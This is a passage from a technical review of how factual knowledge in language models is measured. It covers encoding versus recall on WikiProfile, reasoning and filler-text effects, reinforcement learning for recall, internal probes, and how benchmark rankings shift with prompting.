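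The measurements are stable. Resampling the eight answers changes the share of facts that pass a test by about half a percentage point at most. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the main one, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Under a much stricter threshold, where g must exceed 0.99 on every test, GPT-5 still encodes about 91% of the facts but directly recalls only 47%.

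### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Even with a different threshold, a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but as not known if it fails once. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, arguing that reproducing a fact in any one context is enough evidence that the model stores it, and that real knowledge shouldn't depend on how or in which direction someone asks. Both rules are reasonable, but together they produce a gap even if the source text makes no difference.

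Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the article, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing at least one of two tests is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and its chance of passing all four of four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. On a benchmark, it would then score 99% for facts encoded and 66% for facts known, which is not far from GPT-5's 95% and 62%.

Real results aren't independent, since two phrasings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. But failures in the two directions overlap surprisingly little, so requiring success in both adds together two mostly separate groups of failures. Of the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it answers 83.0% correctly in both direct phrasings and 74.0% in both reverse phrasings. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 61% would pass in both directions, compared with the actual figure of about 65%.

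The published breakdown of errors makes it possible to estimate the gap under other rules. The figures below are shares of all facts that the model encodes but fails to answer without thinking:

| What the model must get right | GPT-5: gap | Gemini 3 Pro: gap |
|---|---|---|
| All four plain questions | 34% | 26% |
| Both direct questions | 16% | 13% |
| Both phrasings in at least one direction | 9% | 6% |

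The middle row is a fairer comparison than the first because the direct questions have the same answers as the source-text prompts, and the gap there is half as large. The last row is closer to the lenient rule for encoding, and its gap is about a quarter of the original. This row is probably too generous, because it credits the model with facts that it can give in only one direction, and a user may need the other.

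The best comparison would be between the contextual question and the direct question alone, with the same threshold for each. The two questions have the same answer and nearly the same wording, so any difference in results would come from the article's text. Calderon and colleagues collected the answers needed for this, but their profiles merge the contextual question with the completion test, and their results for direct questions require both phrasings. Their figures therefore allow only an approximate comparison.

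They also report that phrasing doesn't matter, because they found no significant effect in 104 comparisons between questions worded close to the article and conversational ones. This shows that neither style is easier on average, but a model can have the same success rate on both and still miss different facts with each. A fact counts as known only if the model succeeds with both phrasings, and the SimpleQA results showed that such a rule can lower a score considerably.

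Even under the most lenient rule in the table, GPT-5 fails on about 11% of all facts in both directions, and it has encoded roughly three quarters of those. Gemini 3 Pro fails on 7% and has encoded about four fifths of those. Most of these failures are therefore still failures of recall, not of storage, provided that the source-text prompts really detect storage.

### Memory and guessing from the article

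Like the masked passages given to BERT, the source-text prompts leave out the answer but may still help a model guess it, and how much they help depends on the fact. Nothing in the article about Love and Money makes "Bobby Paterson" a likely name for a bassist, so a model that completes the sentence correctly has almost certainly stored something about the band. In another WikiProfile question, the model must name the institution that received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. The answer, the American Museum of Natural History, is a sensible guess for any fossil on loan to an American museum.

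Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off in the encoding tests to keep models from inferring the answers. That prevents a long chain of reasoning, but a model can still make a plausible guess in its first few words, as BERT did with Italian cities. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passes the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so most of the articles don't contain hints that let a weak model guess the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are much stronger, however, and could use hints that Gemma misses.

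Two controls could settle this. A tester could use articles about events after the model's training data ended, where success would have to come from the text. Or the tester could replace the real names with invented ones, as suggested earlier for masked passages.

The results with thinking are indirect evidence that the source-text test doesn't mainly measure how much an article gives away. If it did, it should do little to predict which questions the model can later answer without the article. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't encoded. For GPT-5, the figures work out to about 64% and 17%, although the second is based on only about 100 facts.

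Some of the difference probably arises because some facts are easier, so a model can both guess them from an article and work them out by thinking. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because a fact counts as known only if the model gives mostly correct answers to four questions in two directions. A model that guessed Paterson's name by luck would not also produce the name of his band.

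The evidence for storage is therefore stronger for some of GPT-5's lost keys than for others. Thinking recovers 21.5% of all the facts, and the model answers these without any source text. It fails to recall another 12.2% of all the facts even with thinking. These count as stored only because of the source-text test, although the model may answer some of them in one direction. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding figures are 14.9% and 10.9%.

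The recovered shares slightly overstate what a user would see with thinking switched on, because a fact that a model recalls without thinking stays in the direct recall profile even if the model gets it wrong with thinking. The total of known facts is therefore an oracle score over only two modes.

### Rare facts

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong*, an August 2026 blog post about WikiProfile, also objects that the definitions will always produce a gap, because they pair a loose test for storage with a strict one for recall. The post still defends the main conclusion because the gap is much larger for obscure facts than for popular ones. It argues that if the gap came only from the choice of tests, the difference between rare and popular facts should be similar on both tests.

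The comparison uses Wikipedia page views. Popular facts come from the most viewed fifth of the pages and rare facts from the least viewed fifth. The recall figures are shares of the encoded facts, without thinking:

| Model | Encoded: popular | Encoded: rare | Recalled: popular | Recalled: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
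| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1% | 65.4% | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2% | 49.6% | 47.3% | 24.8% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, rarity lowers encoding by 3.5 points and recall by 21.3. Calderon and colleagues infer that leading models have stored most rare facts and that the difficulty is now retrieving them. Earlier work usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity.

The difference between the encoding and recall gaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores close to 100% leave little room for a gap. GPT-5 fails to encode 1.6% of popular facts and 9.3% of rare ones, nearly six times as many. Its failure rates for recall are 22.2% and 47.1%, so rarity only about doubles them. The Gemma models' scores are further from 100%, and their two gaps are about the same size. In the 27B model, the gap is 22.7 points for encoding and 24.0 for recall, and in the 12B model it is 24.6 and 22.5.

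Two tests of the same memory, one easier than the other, could therefore produce this pattern even if rare facts were not especially hard to recall. Still, GPT-5 can complete the source text for most of the rare facts it misses. Thinking also adds 20.1 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and only 11.3 to its recall of popular ones, though here too the popular facts had less room to improve.

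### Larger models

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model has not encoded falls steeply with size, while the share that it has encoded but can't recall grows and then levels off:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure, even with thinking | Encoded facts directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 37% |
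| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 47% |

Access to stored facts improves with size in this model family, but not fast enough to keep up with storage. The last column, calculated from Calderon and colleagues' profiles, shows that the 27B model directly recalls nearly half of the facts it has encoded, compared with about one in seventeen for the 1B model. This is evidence against their conclusion that scaling increases what these models store but doesn't necessarily improve what they can access. Recall failures become more common with size mainly because a larger model has more encoded facts that it could fail to recall.

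A newer model can do worse than an earlier one. GPT-5.2 encodes 92.1% of the facts, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5, and without thinking it recalls 57.0%, compared with 61.8%.

### Reverse questions and multiple choice

Models that have learned "A is B" often fail when a question gives B and asks for A, a weakness known as the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows it in all 13 models, although the difference is small for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The following figures are shares of the encoded facts that a model answers correctly in both phrasings, without thinking:

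| Model | Open, direct | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 78.8% | 84.1% |

When given four answers to choose from, nine of the 13 models do better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. They got the same result when they did not restrict the comparison to encoded facts, and when they ran it separately for each type of answer.

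To name Paterson's band without answer options, a model must get from Paterson to Love and Money. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can instead start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the order in the article. It could therefore answer the multiple-choice question even if it had stored the link only in that order. The result is better evidence that the model has stored the fact in some form than that it has stored it in both directions.

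The wrong options may also be easier to eliminate in reverse questions. For Paterson's band, they are Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, but Friends Again already appears in the question as the other members' former band. In the direct version, all three wrong options are names of people, including two of the band's other founders. GPT-4.1 does slightly worse on direct questions with four options than with none, so the wrong options there must be quite tempting. The two multiple-choice tests are therefore not equally hard, and comparing their scores gives only weak evidence about the effect of a fact's direction.

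On open questions, thinking raises GPT-5's score by 12 points for direct questions and 19 for reverse ones, which reduces the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Because the model has to produce the band's name itself, this is stronger support for the view that it has stored the facts but fails to recall them when the question is reversed.

### Later tests

In August 2026, Calderon and Yona published a summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that repeats the main figures for the same 13 models. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are not among them, so the exact percentages may no longer describe the best models. Encoding is already nearly as high as it can go on this benchmark, so any further progress would have to be in recall.

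Other researchers have looked for facts that a model stores but fails to recall without using source text, though they don't always define an encoded fact the same way. *On the Tip of the Tongue* counts a fact as encoded if at least one of 16 sampled chains of reasoning reaches the answer, a criterion it attributes to Calderon and colleagues. WikiProfile's own criterion requires the source text and excludes reasoning. By the 16-sample criterion, Llama-3.1 8B had encoded the answers to 59% of the questions it got wrong, and the 70B model had encoded 47% of the answers it missed. These figures include any lucky guesses among the 16 attempts, while WikiProfile's may include guesses from the article.

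In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a contest to list from memory all the objects for a given subject and relation. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, scored 0.6836 when it continued a text. Its instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681 through the chat interface. Khalil and Mourad attribute the lower score to the changed weights, not to the way of prompting. If they are right, a chat model's answers can understate what its base model had stored, but the comparison can't show whether the tuning erased those facts or only made them harder to reach.

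## Recall gained by reasoning, sampling and further training

When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 think before answering the same questions, it gave many facts that it had encoded but had not produced when answering directly. A tester can also sample many answers to one question, train the model further or read the network's internal numbers. Some of these methods recover the same missing facts, since repeated attempts with reasoning fixed most of the errors that First-Token Cueing had fixed. However, each method also gives a model new ways to answer correctly without having stored the fact.

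### Reasoning on one-step questions

Written reasoning has an obvious use in questions with several steps, but it is less clear why it should help with "Who is the author of this book?", where the model either recalls the answer or doesn't. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) studied such questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. The study used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which turns Wikidata facts into questions. The EntityQuestions sample covered only manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses, because these relations have many possible answers.

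They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of k sampled answers. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 100, the chance is 2% for k = 1, 19% for k = 10 and 75% for k = 50. The score is the average over all questions. It is an oracle score, like the one for sets of prompts, except that the attempts differ by chance and not by wording.

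Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k increased. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, scores with and without it should be about the same at large k. Gekhman and colleagues therefore conclude that reasoning brings out correct answers that are practically unreachable without it. This is fairly good evidence, but the written reasoning often lists several candidate answers. This may make the model's guesses more varied, which would also raise pass@k.

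The gain doesn't seem to come from the extra steps that reasoning allows. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions need only one step, and the others did not benefit more, although there were too few of them to compare precisely.

### Meaningless text in place of reasoning

A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Text written before the answer gives it more computation, whatever the text says. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. The scores for a single answer are:

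| Text before the answer | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 2.5% of SimpleQA questions and 3.9% of EntityQuestions, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, meaningless text produced most of the gain for a single answer, though it did not fully match ordinary reasoning over the whole range of k.

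Some of this gain could come from the reasoning mode itself, if the model had more training in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by inserting "Let me think." only once. The full-length version scored consistently higher, so the amount of text matters too. On SimpleQA, however, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The repeated sentence contains no information about the answer, so the extra correct answers must come from what the model has learned, though some could be better guesses. In one published example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave the correct year, 2018, after the meaningless text. This one-year change could be recall or luck.

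### Related facts, true and invented

The content of the reasoning also helps recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people.

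To test this, they used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts already in the question and any statement that gave the answer. Then they switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model scored considerably higher with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length, and they recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning.

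Unlike an oracle context, this list comes from the model's own memory, so a higher score is better evidence of stored knowledge. The list could still mention the answer while stating a different fact. When Gekhman and colleagues deleted every mention of the answer, the gain shrank but remained considerable. A list can also help by elimination. Once the model has listed nine kings, for example, it no longer needs to consider those names.

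The model can also generate false statements while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check each fact extracted from the reasoning. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate these differences. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They still found fewer correct answers when a fact was false, but the effect appears to be much smaller. Keeping only the reasoning whose facts were all true, instead of all reasoning that contained facts, raised accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

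### Rewarding correct answers

Language models learn to reason mostly on mathematics and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether models could learn to reason better about facts. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions from TriviaQA using reinforcement learning. This method rewards the model for generating correct answers and makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

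After training, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from the surrounding text, the score rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%. Most of the 27-point gain therefore came from changes in the form of the answers. The reasoning did not look clearly better, and the model often just named the right answer sooner.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed written reasoning altogether. They told models to give only a short answer, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether it was correct. For each training question, the model being trained sampled five answers. Each answer's reward r was 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the training used the advantage

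A = (r − mean reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

If one of the five answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2 and the others get about −0.5. If four are correct, each correct answer gets only about 0.5. A correct answer therefore gets more weight when correct answers are rare, and the model learns nothing from a question if all five answers are right or all five are wrong.

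Yang and colleagues kept the training facts apart from the test facts. For each test question, they looked for similar training questions and deleted the test question if a language model judged that both asked for the same fact. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, this left 3,300 of 3,610 test questions. They also trained the same models in the ordinary supervised way, by showing them the correct answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are:

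| Test questions | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.15% | 29.5% | 46.39% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The other models also improved considerably on Natural Questions, by 14 points for OLMo-2-7B and 15 for Qwen2.5-72B. No model improved by as much as one point on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since a model that is right 5% of the time rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the other datasets, where rewards were common, hardly improved SimpleQA scores either. The models may not have stored most of the facts that SimpleQA tests, or may have stored them too weakly for this training to help recall them.

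### Answers that were already within reach

To find out where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from each model before training. After training, they checked which errors in the model's ordinary answers had been corrected. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of the errors where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, but only 6% to 13% of those where none were.

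They also compared pass@k before and after training. With one or two samples, the trained models scored about as high as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap between trained and untrained models had narrowed substantially. This suggests that the untrained models already gave most of the recovered answers occasionally, and training made those answers more likely. In *Thinking to Recall*, by contrast, the lead from reasoning often grew as k increased, although that experiment stopped at 100 samples and used other models.

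A model can produce a correct answer without having stored the fact, because more samples give it more chances to guess correctly, as more prompts do. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. The high pass@256 before training is therefore good evidence that the training did not have to insert the answers, but weak evidence that the model knew them.

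The gain in single answers is more informative, because it requires the model to rank the right answer above the wrong ones. Sampling alone couldn't produce this gain, since accuracy improved only slightly when Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the models before further training.

### Learning or recall when the weights change

Unlike a new prompt, reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could change the number of stored facts (K). K is unlikely to rise much for the test facts, because the training questions did not cover them. But the weights can also encode general information about a dataset, as trained prompts did on LAMA.

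Yang and colleagues separated the training facts from the test facts, but they treated two questions with the same answer and different subjects as different facts, so a training answer could also be a test answer. Qin and Eisner's soft prompts gained far less when the training and test answers did not overlap. Yang and colleagues don't report a test without that overlap.

A control network with random weights would be inconclusive here, because it would almost never produce a correct answer to reinforce, even if the dataset were full of regularities. A better control would reward any answer of the right type, correct or not. If accuracy rose nearly as much with this control, the original training would mainly have taught the model what kind of answer to give.

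The supervised models are a partial control for whether reinforcement learning raised scores mainly by teaching models which answers are common. They saw the correct answers to the same training questions, so they had at least as good a chance to learn this. On Natural Questions, supervised training changed the three main models' scores by between −0.7 and +2.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by 13 to 16 points. This is fairly strong evidence against common answers as the main cause, although supervised training may also have damaged recall, which would offset some of the benefit of learning common answers. The gains from training on one dataset and testing on another are further evidence against this explanation.

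On PopQA, by contrast, supervised training achieved three quarters of Llama's gain and nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's. PopQA builds its questions from 16 Wikidata relations, so a model can learn which answers are typical of each relation, as it can on LAMA.

Grading also inflates the gain a little. In a check of 200 answers, the judge never accepted an answer that people considered wrong, but it rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers given before training and 5 of the 64 given after. If these rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true scores would be about 37% before training and 50% after, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. The sample is small, but a bias in this direction is plausible because the trained models give more definite answers.

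Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions matter most. Training only on questions for which none of the 128 samples had been correct produced 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 31% for questions that the model usually answered correctly. They conclude that rare successes bring out deeply buried facts. But the gain was on facts that weren't used in training, so recovering particular training facts can't explain it. The model must have learned something more general, such as relying less on its first plausible candidate, which would improve recall, or choosing the level of detail that the questions expect, which would mostly improve the form of its answers.

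### Ranking answers from inside the model

All these methods still require the model to produce the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge in a way that doesn't. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one using the model, and count how often a correct candidate scores higher than a wrong one:

knowledge = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

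The result depends on how the candidates are scored. Gekhman and colleagues compared three scores based on the model's output with one based on its internal activations. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe of the activations for the question and answer. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score orders more pairs of candidates correctly than every output score does.

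One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
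| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and only the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. The example is weak evidence of a hidden fact because the question contains the name "Volvo".

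The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on the same four relations as *Thinking to Recall* and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe ordered more pairs correctly than the best output score for every model and relation, with an average relative gain of 40%. The average gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's gap is small because asking the model was often enough to identify the right answer, without probing its internals.

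For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

They also used the scores to choose one answer from the samples. These results are averages for the three models:

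| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample ranked highest by the probe | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| At least one of the samples correct | 44.3% |

A user with access to the model's internals could obtain the 23.7%, but not the 32.0%, which is an oracle score. Gemma had the largest hidden gap, yet the probe scored only one point higher than its ordinary answer.

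### What the probe may have learned

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions from the same four relations, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The output scores were used without any such training. Part of the 40% may therefore come from the labelled examples rather than from a difference between the model's internal states and its output. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the output scores with the same examples.

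Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training data. They also trained mainly on questions that the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones. But they did not remove shared answers, so the probe could have learned which manufacturers and record labels are often correct. This is less likely for questions about spouses and authors, whose answers seldom repeat, and the gap appears there too.

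The form of the answers is a more serious concern for the facts that the model never generated. In training, the correct examples were the model's ordinary answers that exactly matched Wikidata's name. The wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more unusual outputs. The probe may have partly learned to prefer a clean, standard name. In the test, the added correct answer also has Wikidata's standard form, while the wrong candidates are samples. Gekhman and colleagues could check this by adding a wrong answer from another Wikidata fact of the same relation. If the probe often ranked that wrong answer first as well, it would be responding to the form.

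Other studies give mixed evidence about how well probes of a model's hidden states detect false statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an earlier experiment of this kind. With Llama-2-7B, the probe was right about 83% of the time on simple, fixed-wording statements, some of which were absurd when false. They then tested probes on the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. Average accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, against about 50% for guessing.

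This test is demanding because the model's own answers to these questions vary, and because it requires judging each answer against a threshold, which is harder than ranking answers to the same question. Both models in the study are also old. Still, the test shows that success on artificial falsehoods is weak evidence of success on a model's real mistakes.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is drawing on learned associations, not whether the result is true. If so, a wrong answer based on a strong association, such as BMW with B58, produces internal states much like those of a correct answer. This suggests a probe could miss the most convincing errors, though *Inside-Out* reduces the problem by comparing answers to the same question.

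### Probability split between answers

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of all first tokens that could start an accepted form of the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and "Saint", "St" and "C" have a combined probability of about 50%. The model still begins with "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it chooses a single token and "Mos" is the most likely one, at 31%.

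The paper calls an error a commitment failure if the correct answer's tokens have a total probability of at least 20%. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of errors were commitment failures, with the highest share in Llama-3.1-70B. In about 80% of these cases, however, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model gave "Adam Smith" a high probability.

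The remaining cases, where the first token was already wrong, make up 10% of all errors for Llama-3.1-70B and 6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Few of them occur because the right answer's probability is split between different forms of it. In these large models, nearly all of that probability is on one token, but a wrong answer's token has a higher probability. Splitting is mainly a problem in small models and in models without instruction tuning.

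A probability of 30% for the correct answer also doesn't mean that the model has stored the fact. In seven of the smaller models, the total probability was well calibrated, so answers with a total of 30% were correct about 30% of the time. A model calibrated this way will often be wrong when the correct answer has a probability of 30%. These errors show that the model has partial information about the answer, rather than a stored fact that it didn't output.

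### Answers that disappear after fine-tuning

Further training can also make a model worse at stating facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. On a set of TriviaQA facts, the share of open answers that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed. On the open questions, the first token of the correct answer still ranked first in the model's probabilities about as often as before.

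Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of these cases, the new model's error was in the format or length of its answer. For instance, it might begin correctly and then add an explanation, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. When they put four solved examples before the question, the new model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

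Most, but not all, of the apparent loss was therefore a change in how the model answered. The four examples corrected 270 answers, but only 232 had faults of format or length, so at least 38 of the corrected answers had been marked wrong for other reasons. These could include wrong names, refusals and correct answers that failed the exact match.

Chen and colleagues also prevented part of the loss by keeping the model's predictions on 10,000 Wikipedia passages close to the original model's during medical training. They had excluded passages that contained TriviaQA questions or answers. On the full TriviaQA test, the original model scored 65.0%. Ordinary medical training reduced this to 44.0%, while the new method kept it at 51.6%. Training on the same passages in the usual way, instead of matching the original model's predictions, lowered it to 32.9%.

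## What a factual benchmark score supports

Medical training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of TriviaQA facts by 19 points, but adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered most of the answers that seemed lost. Both results are correct, because the first measures the model when asked directly and the second measures it after it has seen what an answer should look like. A claim such as "Llama knows 44% of these facts" is therefore incomplete unless it also says how the model was questioned. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) accordingly defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions, whatever benchmark the questions come from.

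### Three uses of a score

Someone choosing a model for a help desk wants to know how often users will get a right answer. A suitable measure is mean accuracy over wordings that users would plausibly write, with one answer per question and the settings users will have. Wrong answers and refusals should be reported separately, because a wrong answer usually does more harm than a refusal. An oracle score is not useful here, and a tuned prompt's score is relevant only if the product will add that prompt to users' questions.

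Other people need to know how robustly a model knows a fact, for example because the fact will come up in many contexts. For them, the share of facts the model gets right in every wording is a better measure. By this measure, GPT-4.1 loses about a third of its correct answers on SimpleQA. The measure works best where no single answer is common.

Ordinary accuracy can't show how much a model stored in training because, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* points out, it scores facts the model never encoded the same way as facts it encoded but fails to recall. To estimate how much is stored, a researcher needs a test that gives the model a good chance of producing each fact, such as completing the source text, and a control that measures how often the model passes the same test on facts it can't know. Even then, the estimate has a wide margin of error.

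### When the ranking changes

Many readers use scores only to compare models, and might hope that the way of questioning affects all models equally. It often doesn't:

| Models | One way of questioning | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE / BERT-base | Default prompts: 32.1% / 31.1% | Weighted prompts: 43.8% / 39.6% |
| BERT-large / BERT-large with whole-word masking | LAMA-UHN, one prompt per relation: BERT-large ahead | MyriadLAMA, average prompt: 11.0% / 13.6% |
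| Phi3-small / Llama3-8B | No examples, average prompt: 42.6% / 34.3% | No examples, best template: 68.3% / 71.0% |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned / base | No examples: 35.8% / 34.3% | Four examples in the same template: 65.1% / 72.7% |
| Llama2-7B, instruction-tuned / base | No examples: 29.3% / 33.9% | Four examples in the same template: 59.0% / 66.2% |

Jiang and colleagues found that ERNIE's lead over BERT grew from 1.0 point to 4.2 with better prompts, and inferred that such prompts may make differences between strong models clearer. KnowBert, another model with added information about entities, trailed BERT with both kinds of prompt, although its developers had found the opposite. Jiang and colleagues think the results differ because the developers tested KnowBert on names that span several tokens, which LAMA excludes.

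The other comparisons come from Zhao and colleagues. The two large BERT models differ only in whether training hid single tokens or all the pieces of a word together. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change in the models' ranking to LAMA-UHN's small number of prompts. When they drew prompts from MyriadLAMA at random 50,000 times, each model's score had a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as large as the 2.6-point gap between the models' averages. With the best template for each relation, the gap shrinks to half a point. The whole-word model's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from better performance on poor prompts, which matters to users but is little evidence about what the model stores.

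The ranking is more stable for Llama2-7B. The base model beat its instruction-tuned version by 4.6 to 7.2 points in all four of Zhao and colleagues' settings, and they conclude that the model loses some factual knowledge during tuning. The agreement between settings makes the ranking more convincing, but every setting required the model to fill in a missing word, and a model tuned for chat may be at a disadvantage in that format.

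### Equal prompts and separate tuning

Giving both models the same prompts sounds fair, but the prompts may have been tuned on one of them. Jiang and colleagues also tested ERNIE and BERT-base with each other's prompt weights:

| Prompts | Weights learned on | BERT-base | ERNIE | ERNIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined and default | BERT-base | 39.6% | 40.5% | 0.9 points |
| Mined and default | ERNIE | 39.5% | 43.8% | 4.3 points |
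| Mined only | BERT-base | 38.9% | 38.7% | −0.2 points |
| Mined only | ERNIE | 38.0% | 42.3% | 4.3 points |

Within each row, both models received the same prompts with the same weights. Even so, ERNIE's lead ranges from 4.3 points to slightly below zero, depending mainly on which model the weights came from. Using the same prompts is also unfair when their format suits only one model's design. For example, cloze prompts with useful words after the blank suit BERT.

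Using the same prompts for both models is the right choice, however, for predicting users' experience. People will type much the same question into either model, and a model that needs special wording will give them worse answers.

Tuning prompts separately for each model is better for comparing the models' best performance, provided that each model gets the same known facts, candidate prompts and amount of search. This isn't always possible, because training prompt vectors requires access to a model's internals, which testers usually don't have for closed models. One model may also learn more than another from regularities in the known facts, which is a reason to run the random-network control for each model.

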